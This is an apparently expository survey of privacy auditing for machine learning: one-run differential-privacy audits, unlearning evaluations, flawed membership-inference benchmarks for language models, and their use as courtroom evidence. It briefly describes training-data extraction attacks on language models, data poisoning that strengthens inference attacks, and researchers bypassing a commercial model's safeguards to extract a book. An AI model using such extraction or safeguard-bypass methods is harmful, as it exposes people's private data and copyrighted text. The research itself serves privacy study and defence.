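Training a large model even twice may cost too much. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Thomas Steinke, Nasr and Matthew Jagielski proposed an audit that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then guesses the results of the tosses, with the option to skip hard ones. If the claimed ε holds and δ is 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 88% for an epsilon of 2. An auditor who gets 97 of 100 guesses right can reject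 that epsilon, because the chance of doing so well under it is below 0.2%.

The price is a looser bound. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved that such audits can miss even a complete failure of privacy, for three reasons that they illustrate with deliberately simple algorithms:

- An algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record exposes that person completely, but the auditor learns nothing about the other canaries and has to guess.
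- An algorithm that publishes the whole dataset with a small probability, and otherwise nothing, will usually look safe in a single run.
- An algorithm that publishes only whether the number of ones in the data is odd or even mixes all the records together. Someone who knows every record but one can work out the last, as differential privacy assumes, but an auditor who has randomised all of them cannot.

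Keinan and colleagues call the third problem interference. They also audited a small simulation of DP-SGD with an epsilon of 2. When each canary affected its own parameter, which rules out interference, the average bound was 0.49. By a rough calculation, having only 100 guesses would alone have given a bound of about 1.5, so most of the shortfall must have come from typical runs and canaries leaking less than the worst case. Assigning eight canaries to each parameter raised the bound to 0.62, because the extra chances of a confident guess outweighed the interference. The bound also rose when the guesser learned the true answer after each guess, which Keinan and colleagues proved is legitimate.

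*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares the one-run design to a clinical trial in which one patient's treatment affects another's outcome. Assignment is still random, so the usual scores measure the right quantity. But the results for different records are no longer independent, and the paper's guarantee of reliable estimates holds only if no single record changes the model much.

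Other researchers have tightened the bound by using more information from each canary. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) add up how far every noisy update points in a canary's direction. Over many steps, these sums follow two bell curves, one for included canaries and one for the rest. The auditor calculates epsilon from the curves instead of counting correct guesses. On CIFAR-10 with a theoretical epsilon of 8, this gave a bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for an earlier refinement and 3.3 for the method of Steinke and colleagues. However, the bell-curve bound assumes that other records' gradients do not point along the canary's, whereas Steinke's guessing bound holds for any algorithm. Agrawal and colleagues checked this assumption in their experiments. They report catching violations that earlier audits missed, but faulty software could also break the assumption.

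Audits measure a trained model's leakage by attacking it, an idea that comes from the 2017 paper. Agrawal and colleagues call membership inference the "fundamental primitive" of privacy auditing and credit Shokri and colleagues with formalising it. The inequality comes from differential privacy theory, the canaries come from Nicholas Carlini's work on memorisation in language models, and researchers outside Shokri's group developed the strongest audits.

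### When only the final model is published

Shokri's group worked on the upper bound on privacy loss. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that an attacker sees the model after every step, although most developers publish only the final one. Under this assumption, the bound grows with the length of training.

*Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (2021), by Rishav Chourasia, Jiayuan Ye and Shokri, analyses privacy loss when the intermediate steps of training are hidden. It compares two training runs that use the same noise on datasets differing in one record. If the loss function is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere, like a bowl), each step pulls the two models closer together and fresh noise masks the remaining difference, so the record's influence on early steps fades. The paper proves that the privacy loss then levels off exponentially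 fast instead of growing without limit. In 2022, Ye and Shokri extended the result from training on the full dataset at every step to training on small batches, as developers normally do. The work builds on earlier proofs by other theorists that hiding the intermediate steps can improve privacy.

Regularised logistic regression satisfies the condition on the loss, but deep neural networks do not, so the theorems give no guarantee for most models that people want to train privately. The potential benefit of extending them to deep networks is large. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that private training on CIFAR-10 from scratch reached only 60% accuracy with an epsilon of about 1, and needed an epsilon of about 8 to exceed 80%. An epsilon of 8 allows one record to make an outcome about 3,000 times more likely.

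Audits suggest that hiding the steps does not help neural networks much in the worst case. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) attacked only the final model but chose the worst starting parameters they could find, which the proof allows. With a theoretical epsilon of 10, they measured 7.21 on 1,000 MNIST images and 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On the full datasets, they measured 6.48 and 4.96. The full CIFAR-10 result leaves half of the theoretical epsilon unexplained, so "nearly tight" is generous there. Tudor Cebere, Aurélien Bellet and Nicolas Papernot later showed that hiding the steps gives no extra protection if an attacker can insert a crafted gradient at every step. Neither result contradicts the NUS theorems, which concern a different class of models, or shows that an ordinary record in an ordinary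 training run leaks this much.

Modi and colleagues have since deliberately widened the gap between audit results and proven guarantees. Their method removes records that look like outliers to the current model during training, and they proved that this does not weaken the guarantee of DP-SGD. Audits with planted images then gave an epsilon close to zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy. Canaries built to evade the filter were also less effective than they were against plain DP-SGD. Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered training leaks less than the theory allows or the audits miss some of the leakage. This matters to developers who rely on audit results, because a method can pass an audit by discarding the records that auditors plant.

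### Unlearning tests

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen records had never been used. Retraining without those records guarantees this but takes a lot of computation, so most methods adjust the existing model and only approximate the result. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, before the membership inference paper.

The standard test of unlearning uses membership inference. The tester trains one model with a record and then unlearns that record, trains another model without it, and checks whether an attack can tell the two models apart. If unlearning worked, the attack should do no better than guessing. Formal definitions of approximate unlearning use the same inequality as differential privacy, with the unlearned model in place of the one trained with the record. An attack's true and false positive rates therefore also put a lower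 bound on epsilon for unlearning.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024), by Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, showed that the result again depends on the attack. Most earlier studies applied one rule to all records, such as a threshold on the loss. Hayes and colleagues built a separate test for each record, adapting LiRA's comparison of models trained with and without that record. These tests were much stronger on both image and language models, and showed that the earlier ones had overstated how well unlearning protects privacy.

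A single threshold can mislead. If an unlearning method raises the loss on every deleted photo to the average for new photos, the threshold detects nothing. But a clear picture of a cat would have a low loss even if the model had never seen it, so an average loss is suspiciously high for that picture, and a test designed for it can detect this.

The team also found that records are unlearned at different speeds, so stopping at any one point leaves some exposed. Simple adjustments to the stopping rule for individual records did not solve this. Some methods protected part of the deleted data but made other deleted records easier to detect. Unlearning could also increase the exposure of people whose data remained in the model.

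Later studies have extended the criticism. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Nima Naderloui and colleagues argued that evaluations usually delete random records, which are often easy to forget, and compare the results incompletely with retraining. Their tests of individual records found higher privacy risks in leading methods than earlier evaluations had reported. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning without membership inference in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, presented in 2025. They planted corrupted training data and tried to unlearn it with existing methods, but its effects persisted in image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget.

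Chourasia and Neil Shah questioned the standard itself in *Forget Unlearning* (2023). People may decide what to delete after seeing a published model, so their choices depend on the data it was trained on, including records that others have asked to remove. The remaining dataset can therefore carry traces of a deleted record, and even a model retrained on it from scratch may reveal them. An attack that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one cannot detect the problem, because both contain the same traces.

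## Released language models and the dispute over non-member data

In nearly all the studies above, the tester decided which records went into the training data. Outsiders who examine a released language model cannot do that. Its developer trained it once, on a large part of the web, and often keeps the sources secret. Outsiders have to find members and non-members afterwards, without the random split that made the 2017 results easy to interpret.

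### Getting training text out of a model

In data extraction, the attacker recovers training text from the model's output and doesn't need a candidate record to start with. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others did this to OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They had the model write hundreds of thousands of passages, then used membership inference to pick out those it had probably memorised. Low loss alone was not enough to identify these, because the model also gives a low loss to text that is easy to predict, such as one phrase repeated many times. They therefore compared the loss with another measure of the passage's predictability, such as a second model's loss or the passage's size after zlib compression. Of the 1,800 passages they checked, 604 were in the training data, and some of these contained people's names and contact details.

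The filtering step is a membership inference attack, but research on memorisation in language models also had a separate start. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and co-authors planted made-up secrets in training data, such as a sentence containing a random number, and measured how highly the trained model ranked the true number among all possible numbers. Shokri later worked with Tramèr and Carlini on *Truth Serum* (2022), which found that an attacker who poisons less than 0.1% of the training data can make inference attacks on other people's records 10 to 100 times more effective.

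Extraction has become much more powerful since 2021. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported recovering most of the same book from commercial models by Google, xAI and Anthropic, but only a small part from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet before recovering nearly the whole book from it. But copies and quotations of a famous book appear all over the web, so these results are weak evidence about text that a model saw only once.

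Extraction and membership inference also test for different things. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that someone testing for membership needs the text and learns only whether the developer used it. Someone extracting text needs an opening long enough to make the model produce the rest, and a way to check that the result is genuine. Hayes and colleagues concluded from their study of LiRA on language models that the two attacks detect different signs of memorisation. A text that looks safe under one attack may therefore still leak under the other.

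### Old members and new non-members

In 2023, Weijia Shi and others released WikiMIA, a dataset for testing attacks on models that other people had trained. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. A model trained between those dates could have seen only the first group. But the two groups also mention different years, a systematic difference known as a distribution shift, so an attack can succeed by recognising old text.

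Duan and colleagues avoided the problem by using the Pile, a large public collection of text with a randomly chosen test portion. The developers of the open Pythia models trained them on the rest. Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters and released their data and code as a benchmark called MIMIR. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code. On Wikipedia text, the best attack on the largest model scored 0.579. When they replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, the same attack on the same model scored 0.796.

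They gave two reasons for the weak results. First, developers train language models on enormous datasets and go through them about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. In a separate set of models, the attacks improved steadily with the number of passes over the data. Second, non-member texts overlap with the training data. About a third of all seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared somewhere in the training data, as did about three quarters of those in the code non-members.

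Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how widespread the problem was. A blind baseline is a classifier that separates members from non-members without consulting the target model. On WikiMIA, a rule that only checked for dates in 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members at an FPR of 5%, better than the best published attack. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, identified 94.7%. The table compares published attacks with blind baselines on seven of the eight datasets they examined.

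| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA, books | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, old and new articles | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier ones and one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, two adjacent months | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI, captioned images | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
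| Project Gutenberg, older books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the blind classifiers' leads over the attacks are tiny, but even a tie would invalidate the test, because the attack's success could then be explained without any leak from the model. The comparison is a little unfair to the attacks, since the blind classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, which a real attacker may not have, so it is good evidence of flaws in the datasets but weaker evidence of flaws in the attacks.

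Removing the shift afterwards is difficult. LAION-MI used non-members whose captions a classifier could hardly tell from members' on average, yet a few rare characters still identified some members. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) re-examined a dataset that some of them had built from Project Gutenberg books from 1850 to 1910, with similar publication years for members and non-members. A bag-of-words classifier separated the groups almost perfectly, because the site had changed the standard text it adds to each book. After they cut the first and last tenth of every book, the classifier's AUC was still 0.889.

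Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks that researchers had tested on such datasets. They ran five of these attacks on a version of MIMIR in which the bag-of-words classifier found almost no difference, and none did significantly better than guessing.

### CAMIA

The criticism also affects CAMIA, an attack that Shokri helped develop. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. Hongyan Chang did the work as an intern at the browser company Brave, and Shokri is the last author.

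Many earlier attacks averaged the loss over a whole passage, whereas CAMIA examines it token by token. A confident prediction of "Potter" after only the word "Harry" may come from memorisation, but the same prediction after a paragraph about Harry Potter's world is weak evidence of it. CAMIA measures how quickly the loss falls through the passage, how much it fluctuates and how many tokens have a very low loss. It also measures how much the loss drops when the passage is repeated, because repetition helps less with text the model was trained on. One version combines these signals by a fixed rule and needs only some known non-members. The other trains a classifier on labelled members and non-members.

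Most of the tests used a version of MIMIR that keeps a non-member only if less than 20% of its seven-word sequences appear in the training data. Chang and colleagues chose it because a text made largely of training phrases is not a clear non-member. But the filter also favours unusual texts. Duan and colleagues, who created this version, had warned that it makes members and non-members differ, and said they were not recommending it for benchmarks. On arXiv papers, with the largest Pythia model, the filter alone raised the plain loss attack's AUC from 0.527 to 0.787. Meeus and colleagues found that it raised the bag-of-words AUC on arXiv papers from 0.50 to 0.73.

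Chang and colleagues reported their own blind baseline and wrote that a worthwhile attack should beat it. The table shows their results for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and the version of CAMIA that trains a classifier.

| Text | Blind AUC | Loss attack AUC | CAMIA AUC | Loss attack TPR at 1% FPR | CAMIA TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 6.97% | 23.37% |
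| Mathematics problems | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 78.73% | 80.95% |
| GitHub code | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 19.52% | 53.46% |
| PubMed papers | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 15.47% | 27.85% |
| Hacker News | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 3.05% | 3.64% |
| General web pages | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.94% | 1.09% |

On arXiv papers, the loss attack does no better than the blind baseline, a classifier that doesn't use the model, and CAMIA scores 0.06 higher. Across the six kinds of text, CAMIA does well or poorly on the same ones as the blind baseline, as one would expect if much of CAMIA's success came from the filter.

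The rise in TPR from 6.97% to 23.37% is not clearly better evidence for CAMIA, because the blind baseline is a poor guide to what a blind attacker could achieve with so few false alarms. The baseline found no members at the same 1% FPR, where random guessing would have found 1% of them, and it did worse than random guessing on all six kinds of text. Das and colleagues searched for rare words instead, because a few such words can identify some members with near certainty even when members and non-members look alike on average.

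A bag-of-words score well above 0.5 means that a test cannot separate membership from differences in the text, although the attack may still be detecting some real membership. A score near 0.5 rules out only obvious differences in vocabulary, and the groups may still differ in word order, style or a few outlying texts. Beating the baseline does not prove a leak either, because a language model captures far more about a text than word counts do and could assign lower probability to the filtered non-members even if it had never been trained on the members. CAMIA may well detect more membership than the loss attack, but the filtered data cannot show how much more.

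Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a summary for general readers, is less cautious. It says CAMIA nearly doubles detection accuracy and reports a rise in true positive rate from 20.11% to 32.00% on arXiv papers, but does not mention the blind baseline.

### Tests with comparable non-members

One response was to return to random splits. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes and colleagues trained their own target models to test whether earlier attacks had failed because they were weak or because membership inference cannot work on such models. LiRA had modest success, which shows that some membership signal exists. But outsiders can't train the reference models that LiRA would need against a large commercial model.

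Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, showed how to obtain randomly split members and non-members for models that already exist. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the texts used before some point in training do not differ systematically from those used afterwards. If the developer has published the training order and a copy of the model saved at that point, the earlier texts can serve as members and the later ones as non-members. Blind baselines scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than guessing. Wang and colleagues did not test CAMIA, and they left out the attack used by Hayes and colleagues because of the computation it requires.

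The results were better in *OLMO-DETECT* by Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), which uses the fully open OLMo 2 models and better-matched data. They picked non-members that overlap little with the training data, then searched the training data for members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. Bag-of-words classifiers averaged 0.50. Two attacks tied for the best average, at 0.68. One was a version of CAMIA trained on labelled examples, and the other was one of the simplest attacks, the 2021 comparison of loss with zlib size. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other texts.

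When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, more than twice the best attacks' lead over guessing. Their matched groups may also still differ, because they selected non-members that had little in common with the training data but did not match the groups on how often a text's phrases recur in other training texts. A bag-of-words classifier would not detect this difference, so part of the 0.68 could come from the selection.

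A tester who cannot randomise can try to correct statistically for the differences between members and non-members. Even and colleagues' causal approach treats such data like a medical study in which the patients who took a drug already differed from those who did not. A standard correction gives more weight to the non-members that most resemble members. It works only if the tester has measured every relevant difference and both groups contain comparable texts. WikiMIA fails the second condition because all its members are years older than its non-members.

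Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that attacks still work on language models when the tester combines weak signals from many documents. This may suit a publisher with a large archive, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on a single email.

Fine-tuning, or training a released model further on a smaller dataset, lets testers choose the members again. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MIMIR text for three passes and found detectable membership signals. This is a realistic risk because companies often fine-tune on sensitive data. But training on a small dataset several times favours these attacks, and the result does not carry over to text used only once in the model's original training.

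### Membership as evidence in court

Some authors and publishers want to use membership inference to prove that a developer trained a model on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that no attack of the usual kind can do this, however good it becomes. A court would need to know the false positive rate, which is how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer had used the text. Researchers can estimate this rate in a laboratory by training many models without the text. Outsiders cannot do this for a large commercial model, and even its developer would find it too expensive.

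The court needs to know how a model trained without the disputed text would respond to it. Testing the attack on other texts known to be new shows only how the existing model responds to those texts. Comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date reduces the distribution shift, but it limits the proof to a few weeks of material, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier.

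Other researchers proposed comparing a published work with the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a work also changes other text on the web. Even if J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, with Harry Potter and Leo Osborne equally likely, a model trained only on Wikipedia would assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version of the book, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter.

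They show that random identifiers avoid these problems. A publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article, for example hidden in the page's code, and later checks how the model ranks the true number among the alternatives. If the model never trained on it, the true number is no more likely to rank near the top than any other, so its chance of ranking in the top k of N candidates is at most k/N. If it ranks first out of 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. The calculation requires no retraining or separate non-members. The method is essentially the ranking test from *The Secret Sharer*. However, it only helps publishers who added the numbers before the developer collected the data, and only if the model memorised them.

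Zhang and colleagues also accept evidence from watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in published text) and from the extraction of long passages. A model is very unlikely to produce several distinctive sentences word for word by chance. Copyright owners have relied on this kind of evidence in several lawsuits.

Courts may not need these methods when a developer's records show what it trained on. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the court held that training on the books was lawful. Ertan and colleagues note that the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without technical analysis of the model. They also found that attacks become much weaker if the developer paraphrases the texts before training.

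### When the exact text is not what matters

Membership inference tests whether one exact record was in the training data, so near-copies cause problems. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often label non-members as members when they closely resemble one, and argued that an accused company could use this to discredit an auditor in court. Duan and colleagues found the opposite failure in language models. When they replaced a few words of a member with random ones, the attacks often classified the result as a non-member more confidently than they did real non-members.

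Neither answer is much help to someone trying to keep information private. In an example from Duan and colleagues, "Product launch in Q2, 2025" and "Q2 2025 release" reveal the same plan, even if only one of them was in the training data.

Shokri had described a broader limit with Hannah Brown, Katherine Lee, Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah and Tramèr in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). They argued that whether information is private depends on who shared it, with whom and for what purpose. A patient may tell a friend about an illness, and the friend may mention it to relatives in several messages. Membership inference and differential privacy usually treat each message as a separate record, but the secret appears in all of them, and the patient may have written none. The same sentence can be harmless in a newspaper and private in an email. Brown and colleagues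 concluded that developers should train language models on text written for public use.
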